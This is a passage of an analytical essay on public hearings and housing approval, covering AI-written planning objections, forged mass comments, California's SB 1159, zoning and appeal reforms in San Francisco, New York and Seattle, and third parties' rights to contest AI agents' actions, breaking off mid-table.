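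Ending remote comment reduced the number of speakers by an estimated 1.8 per meeting, or 2.4 after allowing for the topics on the agenda. Before the pandemic, meetings averaged about 16 speakers. According to the paper's abstract, ending remote access "reduces the number of speakers", but neither estimate is statistically significant. For the first estimate, the plausible range runs from a loss of about five speakers per meeting to a gain of nearly two.

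The paper is also inconsistent about age. It reports in its introduction that making meetings harder to attend "alters the age makeup" of the speakers, but in its abstract that there was no clear change in who they were. The abstract is right about the cities as a whole, where the average age rose by 1.2 years, well within the range expected by chance. The introduction seems to refer to a further test that split the cities by the average age of their speakers. In cities where that average had been 53 or older, it fell by 3.6 years once remote comment ended. In the other cities it rose by 5.9 years, although that result is less certain.

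Martin and Venugopal suggest that remote access helped different people in different places. Where most speakers were old, it may have let in residents who found it hard to travel, and where they were younger, it may have let in people with jobs and children. That is plausible, but some of the pattern might have appeared even if remote access had made no difference. If a city's speakers were unusually old for a while, their average age would tend to fall anyway, and if they were unusually young, it would tend to rise. The researchers compared the older and younger halves with the same unsplit group of other cities, so the comparison wouldn't remove this drift.

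The fall in speakers was concentrated in whiter cities, which lost an estimated 5.7 per meeting, compared with 0.3 in other cities. Remote access may therefore have added the most speakers in places that already had many white residents, though the 5.7 estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The age gap among speakers narrowed during the pandemic, which is more encouraging for supporters of online meetings. Before the pandemic, a typical meeting had roughly 3.5 matched speakers over 65 and between 2 and 2.5 under 40. The number under 40 was back to its old level by the middle of 2020, while the number over 65 settled at about 2.5. But older people had good reason to avoid crowded rooms in those years, and may have lost the habit of going.

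The experiment covered all council business and didn't report any effect on home ownership, so it can't show whether remote comment brings more renters to housing debates. It does suggest that convenience has a limited effect on who speaks. A comparison of cities at a single point in time supports a similar conclusion, since cities with more speakers per head tended to have a larger age gap between speakers and other voters.

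### From $60 to $5

Under the attendance rule, people weigh their stake and chance of success against the cost of coming, which helps explain why making it easier to take part might not correct the imbalance. In the invented example, with a 5% chance of success and a cost of $60, only the forty adjacent households came.

Suppose the city lets people comment by video from home, and the cost of taking part falls to $5. A 5% chance of avoiding a $500 loss is worth $25 to each of the 200 households further away, so they now take part. A 5% chance of gaining $10 is worth only 50 cents to a renter, so renters still don't. The number of opponents the board hears from rises from 40 to 240, which is everyone who would lose, while the number of supporters stays at zero.

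If the cost of commenting kept falling, the balance would eventually reverse, because a comment is worth $1.80 to each of the 1,000 households looking for a home like the ones in the building, and 50 cents to each of the 50,000 renters.

| Cost of taking part | Opponents | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | 40 | 0 |
| $5 | 240 | 0 |
| $1 | 240 | 1,000 |
| 25 cents | 240 | 51,000 |

The last two rows are much less believable than the first two, because they depend on everyone keeping a 5% chance of swaying the board however many others write in. Even if a comment costs only 25 cents, a renter with $10 at stake needs at least a 2.5% chance to make it worthwhile, and nobody has that in a crowd of 51,000. The same problem affects the second row less severely, because the 200 more distant households need only a 1% chance.

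The example also leaves out things that could help supporters. It puts the same dollar figure on attending for everyone, although an evening out is harder for a nurse on a late shift than for a retired neighbour, so an online meeting helps the nurse more. It also assumes that people act only on what they stand to gain or lose. Martin and Venugopal's own version of the rule adds a term for the satisfaction of being heard or doing one's duty. People who support housing on principle might well give up $5 of their time for it, even if they would not give up $60.

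Finally, everyone in the example already knows about the building. In practice, the forty adjacent households probably got a letter, but a renter across the city would have to find the notice and work out what it meant and how the building might affect the rent, and a video link reduces none of that work.

### Objection letters for £45

AI can reduce the work of reading planning documents and writing comments. Some of the best-known services that do this for housing are British and designed for opponents of development. In England, neighbours usually comment on a planning application by writing to the council, so a tool that writes good letters does most of the work of taking part.

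One such service, Objector, analyses an application and ranks the possible objections by their likely impact, according to Out-Law News' *Planning system ‘must keep pace’ with increased AI use in objections*. If it finds valid grounds, the user can pay £45 for a set of letters, reports, speeches and video. The company cross-checks the results of two AI systems, which it says limits errors. Its competitors include one that sells pre-written letters for £99, according to eWeek's *How AI Is Fueling a New Wave of Nimbyism* (2025). Social media campaigns also teach residents to use ChatGPT for their objections.

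Objector's founders, Hannah and Paul George, live in Kent. They estimate that they had spent hundreds of hours on the planning process, opposing the conversion of a building near their home into a mosque. They describe the service as a way to "level the playing field" for people who can't afford a specialist lawyer.

Land Journal, a magazine for surveyors, accepts that applicants used to have professional consultants while residents did not, and that AI has reduced this imbalance. An AI-generated report costing £45 gives a neighbour some of the help that used to require an engineer's training or the money for a private traffic study.

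But a planning decision affects more people than the neighbours and the developer. Objector narrows the gap between those two but may widen the gap between the neighbours and the people who would live in the building. Those people could ask a chatbot for a letter of support, but most don't yet know they have a reason to. At £45 (about $60), the service would also appeal mainly to people with a lot to lose. In the invented example, its only customers would be the forty adjacent households.

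Land Journal reports that planning officers now commonly receive large numbers of nearly identical letters, full of legal claims that have little to do with the proposal. It cites Paul Smith, managing director of the Strategic Land Group, who says a single scheme can attract thousands of long objections based on similar templates. Smith's company promotes land for development, so it has an interest in the matter. But Law360's *Property Lawyers Battle Flood Of AI-Generated Claims* similarly reports that real-estate lawyers are seeing a surge of lengthy and often meritless challenges, from planning objections to court cases over infrastructure.

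Planning Portal's *Planning news 13 November 2025* (2025) notes that some of the letters cite court cases and appeal decisions that don't exist. An invented case takes seconds to generate and perhaps an hour to rule out. If officials rely on one, the decision may end up in court, and if they check every citation, decisions take longer for everyone. Either way, the objection causes delay, which can help an opponent as much as a good argument.

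It is hard to tell how common this is. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 countries in which officials or another credible source blamed AI for a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a public service. The cases include consultations on English local plans, which set out where a council will allow building. In 87% of the cases, people used AI to write text and handled the rest of the process themselves. Submissions became longer or more complicated in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%. But the paper includes only cases that someone had already attributed to AI, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT existed. It is therefore evidence that officials in many places believe they have this problem, but not of how much AI contributed to it.

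### Instructions addressed to the AI

The Local Government Association, which represents English councils, has responded by trying to improve the letters. Its Planning Advisory Service wrote *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* for AI systems to follow, and councils can adapt the text and put it on their websites. Under the guidelines, an AI system that can't confirm a policy or court case should say so instead of guessing. It should keep a comment on a planning application to between 800 and 1,000 words, add a footer disclosing that AI helped, and prompt users to remove anything they don't understand. It must not encourage automated mass submissions.

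The guidelines depend on goodwill, since a company that sells objections can ignore them. Iain Gilbey, a planning lawyer at Pinsent Masons, which publishes Out-Law News, would go further and have councils accept only comments that declare whether AI helped to write them. A dishonest writer could still leave the declaration out.

Following the guidelines would unintentionally hide some objectors' motives, because AI systems would avoid mentioning property values, which English planning law doesn't treat as a valid reason to refuse a building. A homeowner who is worried about the sale price would therefore get a letter about traffic and privacy. Planning lawyers have presumably done this for clients for decades, but if every objector has the same help, motives will be even harder to identify than they were when people wrote the comments themselves.

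### Who gains from help with writing?

AI might reduce inequality among the people who do comment, since many residents have something useful to tell a council but struggle to put it in a form officials take seriously. Arsenault and Kreps (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, tested this with a survey experiment in which people drafted public comments with and without help from a language model. At every level of education, the help made writing significantly easier and the comments received higher ratings for quality. It did not improve people's understanding of the policy, which still depended most on their education.

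Arsenault and Kreps think AI may help less educated people reach the standard at which policymakers take a comment seriously. Whether this gets them a hearing depends on how officials choose which comments to consider. Suppose AI raises a less educated writer's comment from 5 to 7 out of 10 and a graduate's from 7 to 9 (invented scores). If officials consider every comment that scores at least 6, both writers now get a hearing, where only the graduate did before. But if officials consider only the best few comments, the graduate is still two points ahead, and AI has not improved the less educated writer's chances.

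The experiment also asked people to write, so it doesn't show who would have written without being asked. Help with drafting is no use to a renter who never hears about the project.

The result on understanding matters especially for hearings. A well-argued letter used to be some evidence that its writer had read the plans and could answer questions about them. If a board asks a resident who submitted an AI-written drainage objection what size of pipe would solve the problem, the resident may not be able to answer, even if the objection is correct. Officials can still check each objection on its merits, but they have lost a quick way of deciding which objections to check first.

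### Twenty thousand emails

All of this assumes that a person is behind each comment. In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in Southern California, rejected a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing it. The board usually receives only a handful of comments on an agenda item.

*SB 1159* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a Los Angeles Times investigation of the emails. A public affairs consultant had sent them through a company that advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". When the regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written the messages and knew nothing about them. The company denies using AI.

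The newspaper reported that at least three of the people contacted were unaware of the messages, but a later letter to the committee from associations of California's cities and counties said "many" were. Nobody can estimate how many of the 20,000 were false without knowing the size of the sample. Insiders at the agency told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, though they can't know how the board would have voted without them. If the company is telling the truth about AI, this was an old-fashioned mass mailing that used some people's names without their knowledge, and a ban on AI would not have stopped it.

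A similar campaign may have targeted the San Francisco Bay Area's air regulator. According to the committee's analysis, the San Francisco Chronicle found residents who had never sent the comments submitted in their names.

Neither case was about housing, but the method would work there too. Hearings favour groups whose members each have a lot at stake, but these groups are often weakened by their small size. A campaign like this can make forty people, or one company, look like thousands. It would also work for developers, who often have few allies at a hearing and may be tempted to invent some. The count of supporters and opponents might then look more balanced while the board learns less from it about what the public wants.

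### California's law on AI and public comment

California responded with a law, SB 1159, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. The text is in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), a page on a site that tracks legislation. Like most Californian laws passed in 2026, it should take effect on 1 January 2027. It has three main parts:

1. In seven state laws, including those on open meetings and environmental review, words such as "person" and "member of the public" do not include AI systems, autonomous agents or robots.
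2. Nobody may knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency or appeared before it.
3. People may use AI for their own comments and requests, provided that the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".

The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) summarises the law as requiring public comments at local meetings to come from real people, "not AI bots". That is accurate, but people don't have to write the comments themselves. A neighbour could legally send one objection letter bought from a service like Objector. A consultant who used AI to submit 20,000 letters in people's names without their consent would break the law. It would probably be legal for the consultant to persuade 20,000 real people to send AI-written letters themselves, because each person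 would have commented only once.

The law's practical effect may be small. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that no government agency was treating AI systems as people, and called the bill's effect "not entirely clear". At the committee's suggestion, the bill's author added the ban on faking a person's participation, which is probably the law's most useful part.

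Enforcement will be difficult. Agencies may check for AI with a verification tool that another California law requires large AI developers to provide. According to the committee's description of that law, these tools detect AI-generated audio, images and video. They could help identify a fake speaker on a video call, but most comments like those sent to the air regulator are plain text.

Two civil-liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill because officials would have to judge which comments came from humans, without clear criteria. Californians may comment at local meetings under an alias or without giving their name or address. Checking whether a commenter is real could mean questioning people who have a right to stay anonymous, and an agency might dismiss an inconvenient critic as a bot. The allowance for personal use of AI resolves only part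 of this objection, since someone still has to decide what volume is "ordinary".

Verifying identities would stop forged comments, but it would not make the real ones representative. Even a fully verified public can oppose building. In *What the data center votes mean for public engagement* (2026), the planning writer Tom Sanchez calls a ballot probably the most verified kind of public comment, since each voter is registered and counts once. In November 2026, American voters chose to restrict development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Data centres provide no housing, so people may well vote differently on apartments. But the results are a reason not to assume that a wider public will always be friendlier to new building than the people at a hearing.

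### Fees, filters and AI readers

A government that receives too many comments can make commenting harder again. Of the 84 surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected, 14 led to a new obstacle. Japan, for instance, blocked some internet addresses from commenting on its energy plan, and Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. These obstacles are quick to introduce and usually work, but they deter poorer and less digitally skilled people the most. In the invented example, a $30 fee would restore the original imbalance by keeping out the 200 households with a moderate stake and leaving the forty with a large one.

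Schmitz and colleagues prefer measures such as digital identity checks, which let an agency limit how many times each person can submit. These would help against mass mailings but would do little about letters that are merely too long.

The other option is for governments to use AI to read what people wrote with AI's help. Governments introduced AI tools in response to 21 of the 84 surges. One of these tools analyses the sentiment of comments on English local plans. The British government also has a tool called Consult, which helps civil servants analyse casework, according to Out-Law News. Most of the tools that Schmitz and colleagues found handle a single step and leave the decision to officials.

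A summary can influence a decision even if nobody reads the letters behind it. Suppose a council receives 1,000 letters about a proposed building. Seven hundred use the same template about traffic, 299 complain about parking, and one, from an engineer, shows that the drainage plan would flood the street. A sentiment tool would show that everyone is opposed, and a summary of the main themes would cover traffic and parking. Both would be accurate but would omit the flooding problem, which should change the plans.

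Counting sentiment is a particularly poor use of these tools, because the balance of opinion among commenters is the least reliable part of a consultation. A tool that listed each distinct argument once, however many people made it, would be more useful. It would reduce the reward for sending the same letter 700 times, and it would show a single comment from a renter or would-be resident beside the complaints about parking.

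Grouping letters risks losing details that individuals add. Someone who borrows a template may add a sentence about their own flooded cellar, which officials will miss if they treat the copies as one. According to Schmitz and colleagues, authorities in Germany and Japan have already dismissed consultation responses in batches. A council could estimate how much it was losing by having staff read a random sample of letters in full and compare them with the summary. It would need to check whether the missing points came more often from some groups, such as people who write in a second language, because the summary would then add a new imbalance to the one already in the letters.

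## What can replace a hearing on every project?

A government that no longer wants a hearing on every building can hold the debate earlier, when it writes the rules, or give the decision to people who answer to a larger electorate. It can also restrict appeals, or consult a random sample of residents instead of whoever turns up. New York's new rules have already led to the approval of a building that its neighbours would probably have stopped. But in most places that have made such changes, opponents have found other places to object.

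### Settling the rules in advance

Under by-right approval, the public debates the plan instead of each building. California's SB 35, passed in 2017, requires it in cities that fall behind on their state housing targets. As Manji and Finnigan (2023) explain in *Progress Implementing SB 35*, officials in those cities can judge apartment buildings in built-up areas only against objective standards. Such a standard can limit height to 40 feet, for example, but can't require a building to be "in keeping with the street."

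SB 423, which the governor approved in October 2023, extended and widened the law. Cities must still consult Native American tribes before accepting an application, according to the law firm Burke, Williams & Sorensen. California removed the general hearing but kept consultation for one group with a particular interest in the land.

Between 2018 and 2021, developers used or applied to use SB 35 for 156 projects with 18,215 proposed homes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A California housing law led to thousands of new homes, report says* (2023). Some of those homes may never be built, and some would have won approval without the law. The total is also small compared with Los Angeles's state target of 457,000 homes. Still, in a report quoted by Planetizen (2023), affordable-housing developers told researchers that the law had made approval faster and more certain.

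The law helps only projects that qualify. A 2023 state audit found that San Francisco still took more than three years on average to approve new housing, longer than anywhere else in California, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Reforms Spur Faster Housing Approvals in California* (2024).

San Francisco's own 4–3 vote in December 2023 covered many more buildings. Projects using the state density bonus had needed a hearing because someone had to make the formal findings the bonus law requires, according to a letter from the San Francisco Planning Department (2023). The commission let the planning director approve these projects instead. 48 Hills argued that almost every developer of market-rate housing would use the bonus, so in practice the staff could approve any new market-rate building without public input. The commission's cancelled meetings in 2026 fit that prediction, though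 weak financing also kept projects away.

One critic asked what would happen if the next planning director were someone like Mohammed Nuru, the city's former head of public works, who went to prison for corruption. That risk is a good reason to limit officials' discretion, which by-right approval does. An official who can only check a building's height against a fixed limit has less to offer in exchange for a bribe than one who can decide whether the building suits the street.

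The main objection is that no plan can foresee every problem. If an engineer who lives next door finds that a building would flood the street, but the drainage standard doesn't cover the problem, the staff must approve the building anyway. The city can improve the standard for later projects, but that won't prevent this building from flooding the street.

People also pay less attention to a plan than to a building next door, though this affects supporters and opponents differently. A renter in the invented city gains only $10 from one building but $2,000 from a plan that allows 200 of them. If the renter values an evening at $60, attending a hearing on the plan is worthwhile if it has at least a 3% chance of swaying the result. In a city of 50,000 renters, no single renter has that much chance, but one with $2,000 at stake needs much less public spirit to attend than one with $10 at stake.

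Opponents also turn up to hearings on plans. In September 2025, San Francisco's commission considered the Family Zoning Plan, which would allow more housing across the city. *Planning Commission Approves Family Zoning Plan* (2025), by GrowSF, an advocacy group that supported the plan, reports eight hours of public comment followed by another 4–3 vote, with the commissioners split along the same lines as before. According to GrowSF, the plan made room for about 36,000 homes, while the state requires the city to permit 82,069. If neighbours persuade a city to allow too little housing in its plan, by-right approval will speed up projects but still deliver too few homes.

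### Giving the decision to the whole city

Suppose a city has ten districts, and a new apartment building costs the residents of its own district $100,000 in total but lowers rents by enough to be worth $20,000 to each of the ten districts. Any district that decides alone will refuse the building, because it would lose $80,000. But if all ten districts accept one, each gains $200,000 and loses $100,000. A citywide decision can achieve this better result, which is roughly what the San Francisco voters in Hankinson's study seemed to want.

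New York used to decide rezonings almost district by district. The City Council had the final vote, but by a custom called member deference, it followed the wishes of the member whose district contained the site. This gave that member something close to a veto.

In November 2025, New York City voters passed housing measures that changed the city's charter, with over 56% of the vote according to unofficial results in Brownstoner's *Affordable Housing Ballot Measures Prevail*. The table summarises the main changes described in Ballotpedia's *New York, New York, Question 4, Affordable Housing Appeals Board Charter Amendment* and the New York City Charter Revision Commission's *Appendix B*.

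| Project | Final decision before | Final decision now |
|---|---|---|
| Rezoning that would create affordable housing | City Council | City Council, unless two of the mayor, the Council speaker and the borough president reverse it |
| The same, in the 12 districts that built the least affordable housing (from January 2027) | City Council | City Planning Commission, which the mayor controls |
| Publicly financed affordable housing that needs a zoning change | City Council | Board of Standards and Appeals, if the developer takes that route |

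Community boards, which are local advisory bodies, can still comment on all of these.

The first result came in February 2026. Developers wanted to build 183 apartments and 65 long-term care units in Bay Terrace, a suburban part of Queens. Residents packed the meetings, and the community board voted 31–1 against. Garber (2026) reported in *Why a NIMBY Councilmember Said Yes to Affordable Housing* that the local councilmember, Vickie Paladino, also opposed the project but voted for it to avoid being overruled. The Council approved the project unanimously and without changes. Paladino told City Limits (2026) that the measures were designed "to force our hand on unpopular projects".

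The threat doesn't always work. In December 2025, a developer withdrew a 263-home proposal in Jackson Heights because councilmember Shekar Krishnan wanted cheaper apartments than the developer said it could afford. The company would not tell Garber why it hadn't used the appeals board. It owns other sites in Queens and may need the goodwill of local politicians.

Members can still win concessions by holding out. Lincoln Restler opposed Monitor Point, a development of more than 1,000 apartments in Brooklyn, until the developer raised the affordable share to nearly half (Miller, 2026, *City Council greenlights Gotham’s controversial Monitor Point*). Neither Restler nor Krishnan was obviously acting for homeowners. Both wanted more affordable homes, but the same tactic produced nothing in Krishnan's district. A reform that weakens local members will prevent some refusals like Krishnan's, but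 it will also lose some concessions like the one Restler won.

The new process for the twelve districts hasn't started yet, but it has already changed what people propose. One developer owns a large site in Bay Ridge, Brooklyn, that holds a single-storey Staples shop. Engquist (2026, *In Bay Ridge, impossible to build becomes impossible to stop*) writes that under the old rules, asking the Council to allow a few hundred apartments there "was not even worth trying".

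The area's councilmember, Kayla Santosuosso, responded with a local rezoning plan intended to get the district out of the fast track, as City Limits' *A Rezoning Grows In Brooklyn* (2026) reports. The plan could be a way of avoiding apartments or the response the reform was meant to provoke, depending on how many homes it allows.

*New apartments are coming and there’s nothing these 12 neighborhoods can do* (Brand, 2026) quotes Phil Wong, a Queens councilmember, who objects that the process "gives developers more power while residents, community boards, and local councilmembers get less". Residents keep their votes for mayor, as do people elsewhere in New York who might want to move to Queens, but people outside the city still have no vote.

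A more serious danger is that a citywide majority will put everything it dislikes in one place. If all ten buildings in the invented city went into one district, that district would lose $800,000 and the other nine would gain $200,000 each, so the plan would pass by nine districts to one. Urban renewal did much the same to some neighbourhoods. New York's rule offers some protection, because it takes away the Council's vote only in the districts that have recently built the fewest affordable homes.

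### Restricting appeals

A city can also keep its hearings and change who may appeal, to whom, or when. In Seattle, anyone could pay $120 to challenge the environmental study behind a proposed zoning change before the city's hearing examiner, and the appeal could delay the council's vote. In July 2026, the council voted 5–4 to end these appeals for citywide plans and area-wide rezonings. Opponents must now go to a county court or to a state tribunal called the Growth Management Hearings Board, as Packer (2026) reported in *Seattle Council Reins In Growth Plan Appeals in Narrow Vote*. They must also wait until the council has passed the measure, according to KNKX's *Opposing Seattle's growth plans just got harder* (2026). People can still challenge the studies for individual projects.

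A coalition of neighbourhood groups had used the old route in 2017 to delay zoning changes across the city into 2019. The bill's sponsor, Eddie Lin, said that the same few people appealed "again and again" and that at least 99% of residents didn't use the process (Barnett, 2026, *With Major Reforms Years Away, City Could Make Temporary Changes*). Lin's percentage is rhetorical and proves little. The right to sue a hospital may protect many patients even though hardly anyone uses it.

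Opponents of the bill argued that the old process was easier for ordinary people to use. Packer replies that advocacy groups and community councils filed most of the appeals that made progress. Both may be right. A court case will usually cost far more than $120, so the reform could leave appeals to the best-funded objectors. Debora Juarez, who voted against the bill, also doubted that appeals were holding up housing and said the average delay was about five months.

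Seattle's next phase of rezoning has still stalled. In September 2026, the state tribunal ruled on a challenge to the city's growth plan that predated the new law. Packer (2026) reported in *Environmental Complaints Against Seattle Growth Plan Thrown Out in State Ruling* that the tribunal rejected the claims about trees and marine habitat but found that the city should have studied more development. The existing plan stays in force while the city does the extra work, which is due within a year. But the proposal to allow more housing along transit corridors and in new neighbourhood centres must wait, according to the Seattle Office of Planning & Community Development's *Addressing the Growth Management Hearings Board Decision* (2026).

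The objectors lost on the trees but still got a delay, and the body that granted it is one of the two that will hear such cases in future. The new law should help with measures the council has already passed, since they can take effect while an appeal continues. It should help less with zoning changes that depend on an earlier plan whose study is still in dispute.

England already gives neighbours a weaker right. They can comment on an application, but only the applicant can appeal against the decision on its merits. An objector can only ask a court to rule that the decision was unlawful. The current dispute is over whether council planning officers or elected councillors should consider the comments. Officers decide most applications, and committees of councillors decide the rest. The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 lets ministers set national rules for dividing applications between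 them. Under proposals ministers published in May 2025, officers would decide every application for fewer than ten homes. Larger schemes would go to a committee only if the chief planner and the committee's chair agreed.

Neighbours could still write in under these proposals, but fewer would be writing to someone they can vote out. New York moved decisions from local politicians towards citywide ones, while England would move them from politicians to employees. That would make decision-makers harder for a few angry residents to frighten, but also harder for anyone to hold to account.

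### Asking people who didn't volunteer

Unlike these reforms, a poll would let officials find out what the public thinks of a building, because the council chooses whom to ask. A random sample of 400 residents measures support to within about five percentage points, which is enough to distinguish 35% support from 15%.

But a random sample gives little weight to people with a lot at stake. The invented city has 50,240 households, forty of them next to the site. If the council polls 400 households at random, there is a 73% chance it won't reach any of the forty. The engineer who knows about the drainage will almost certainly not get a call. A council that uses polls therefore needs another way to collect information from the neighbours. It could ask them for facts in writing and use the poll to estimate public opinion.

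The wording of the question also matters a great deal. The San Francisco renters Hankinson surveyed gave opposite answers about the city and about their own neighbourhood, so a council could get the answer it wanted by choosing which one to ask about.

Citizens' panels are meant to produce more considered answers. A city invites people at random, chooses a balanced group from those who accept, and gives them time to question experts before they make a recommendation. Toronto set up a Planning Review Panel in 2015 by writing to 12,000 randomly chosen households. About 500 people volunteered, and a lottery picked 28 of them to match the city's population on traits such as age, sex and whether they rented or owned. The members met repeatedly over two years and advised planners on proposed policies and guidelines, not on whether to approve particular buildings. Their advice wasn't binding, so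 any effect on how much housing got built is hard to trace.

Only about 4% of the invited households produced a volunteer, so the panel was still self-selected. The lottery could correct for having too many homeowners, but not for having too many people who enjoy going to planning meetings. The panel's 28 members were also too few to measure opinion, since even a random group of that size could be off by about 19 percentage points. A panel like this is better for finding out what residents think once they understand the trade-offs, and why.

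Neither method reaches would-be residents unless the sample extends beyond the town. A council could draw the sample from everyone within commuting distance, many of whom might move to the town. Residents may not accept this, since few people in the survey by de Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues wanted would-be residents to have priority even to speak.

### Does the opposition disappear?

Some opposition fades when a building needs no hearing, because people have less to organise around. But people who care a lot look for another way to be heard. In New York, Paladino joined an unsuccessful lawsuit to block the ballot questions, and the City Council spent public money on mailers and advertisements criticising them, Brownstoner reported. After the vote, the dispute continued over an appointment. The Council confirmed John Mangin as chair of the Board of Standards and Appeals in September 2026,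 after a tense hearing at which critics called him dismissive of residents' concerns, according to City Limits' *City Council Approves Mamdani's Nominee for Key Housing Post, Despite 'Reservations'* (2026). The board can now approve some affordable housing without the Council, so neighbours have more reason to care who runs it.

Making opponents fight over plans and elections is probably still an improvement, because more people vote than attend hearings, but a single defeat then matters more. An appeal against a building in Seattle delays that building, while the ruling on the city's growth plan has held up rezoning in about thirty neighbourhoods.

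### What do tenants lose?

Most of these reforms take a power away from tenants as well as homeowners, and tenants sometimes need it more. When San Francisco's commission gave up its density-bonus hearings, activists lost the chance to show commissioners that a project had displaced tenants and so didn't qualify. The commission's president, Rachel Tanner, asked for regular reports on the staff's decisions, and the planning director agreed. Those reports may reveal a pattern of mistakes, but they will come too late to help a tenant whose building has already been demolished.

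A city could keep this protection without keeping the hearing. It could give anyone thirty days after an application to submit evidence that tenants had lived in the building, and have staff rule only on that question. Neighbours could not use the procedure to object to the proposed building's height. It would delay some projects and attract some false claims.

Tenants have also used hearings to bargain for things the rules don't guarantee, such as an apartment in the new building at their old rent. If the city thinks they deserve that, it can write the guarantee into the standards every project must meet. Tenants would then get it even if they couldn't attend a hearing.

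## Would a right to be consulted over an AI system's actions be captured in the same way?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out actions for someone, such as booking, paying, filing or changing records. Its actions can affect people who neither ordered them nor operate the system. In some settings, such as a clinic that moves one patient's appointment to make room for another, a right for these third parties to be consulted would probably go wrong much as housing hearings do. In other settings, the bigger danger is that the organisation using the agent controls the consultation, or that nobody gets a hearing.

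### Four different rights

"Consultation" could mean any of four rights:

1. A say in the system's design. Patients might help to choose the rules by which a clinic's agent moves appointments.
2. Notice before an action. A patient gets a message that the agent intends to move Tuesday's appointment.
3. An objection that pauses the action until someone has considered it.
4. An appeal afterwards, which may reverse the action or lead to compensation.

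Neighbours often have all four over housing, but people affected by AI systems have much less.

### What the law gives people now

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, bars organisations from making a decision about someone solely by automated means if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with that person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on the contract or on consent, the person can ask for a human to step in and can contest the decision.

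The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the change would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states seem to have had similar doubts. The Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026) describes an April text that kept the prohibition but would let a firm rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. On 22 October 2026, member states had just agreed their negotiating position and the European Parliament had not yet settled its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The original Article 22 therefore still applied.

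The EU's AI Act adds two provisions for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. As adopted in 2024, Article 27 requires public bodies and some private firms to assess how a system could affect people's rights before they first use it. They must identify the groups it is likely to affect, but they don't have to consult them. Article 86 lets a person who believes that a decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights ask for an explanation of the AI system's role. It applies even if a human made the final decision (compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, agentliability-eu.pages.dev). An explanation may help someone appeal, but Article 86 doesn't itself create a right to appeal.

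Neither provision is much use yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the main duties for these systems to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those duties include Article 27. It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. Its original date was 2 August 2026, and it sits outside the chapter whose duties the amendment postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk were also postponed. A company could argue that nobody can use the right until those rules apply.

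Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and repealed it weeks before it was due to take effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The replacement starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. Organisations must give notice before using AI to influence these decisions, but a prominent public notice or link is enough.

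If the outcome is bad for someone, the organisation must explain what the AI system did within thirty days. The person can correct false data and ask for a review by a human with the authority to change the decision. However, the organisation chooses the reviewer and has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

| Right | Closest provision | In force in early December 2026? |
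|---|---|---|
| Say in the design | AI Act, Article 27: assess the effects on groups, with no duty to consult them | No |
| Notice before an action | Colorado: a general notice that the organisation uses AI | No |
| Objection that pauses an action | None of these provisions | No |
| Appeal afterwards | GDPR, Article 22: human review of some fully automated decisions | Yes |
| Appeal afterwards | Colorado: human review where commercially reasonable | No |

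The nearest thing to a pause is in another part of the GDPR, which lets a person who objects to certain uses of their own data have those uses restricted while the organisation considers the objection.

These rights belong to the person a decision is about, which leaves out many third parties. If an AI agent buys the last cheap ticket on a train, nobody has made a decision about the traveller who was going to buy it a minute later.

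### Can an outsider challenge an agent?

Companies could offer these rights without waiting for a law. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) looked for signs of such rights in 63 public documents on AI agents, including 46 research papers as well as technical manuals, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They recorded whether a reader of each document could clearly see how the agent acts, who can stop it and what happens when something goes wrong.

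Thirty of the documents clearly described effects on third parties. Only one clearly described a way to contest an action, and it was about designing AI systems that people can challenge, not about a working agent. Another 28 described part of a process for contesting actions. Only two clearly described how to undo or repair an action, and six described a check before a consequential step. By contrast, 40 clearly described the tools the agent could use, and 37 clearly described the records of what it did.

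Those records mostly help developers find faults. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of an airline agent that changes a booking for several travellers. The airline may have a complete log, but a passenger who never spoke to the agent has no reference number for the change and doesn't know whom to ask about it.

The audit suggests that people who build agents think about third parties more often than they give those parties a way to respond. It doesn't show that companies lack complaints procedures. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with a lot of technical detail, one person did most of the coding, and researchers writing about an agent's abilities have little reason to describe customer service. An airline's own terms might allow an appeal that none of the 63 documents mentions.

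### Whom do companies consult?

Companies that develop AI already consult people about its design, though usually not the people a third-party right would protect. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared the aims of official guidance with what happens in practice. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, surveyed 130 people who work on AI, and interviewed ten of them. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended consultation as a way to shift power over AI towards the people it affects.

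Only 11% of the practitioners wanted to give influence to the people affected. Their most common motives were understanding people's needs (58%), understanding their concerns (52%) and making the product easier to use (48%).

| Group | Practitioners who said their system affected it | Practitioners who involved it |
|---|---|---|
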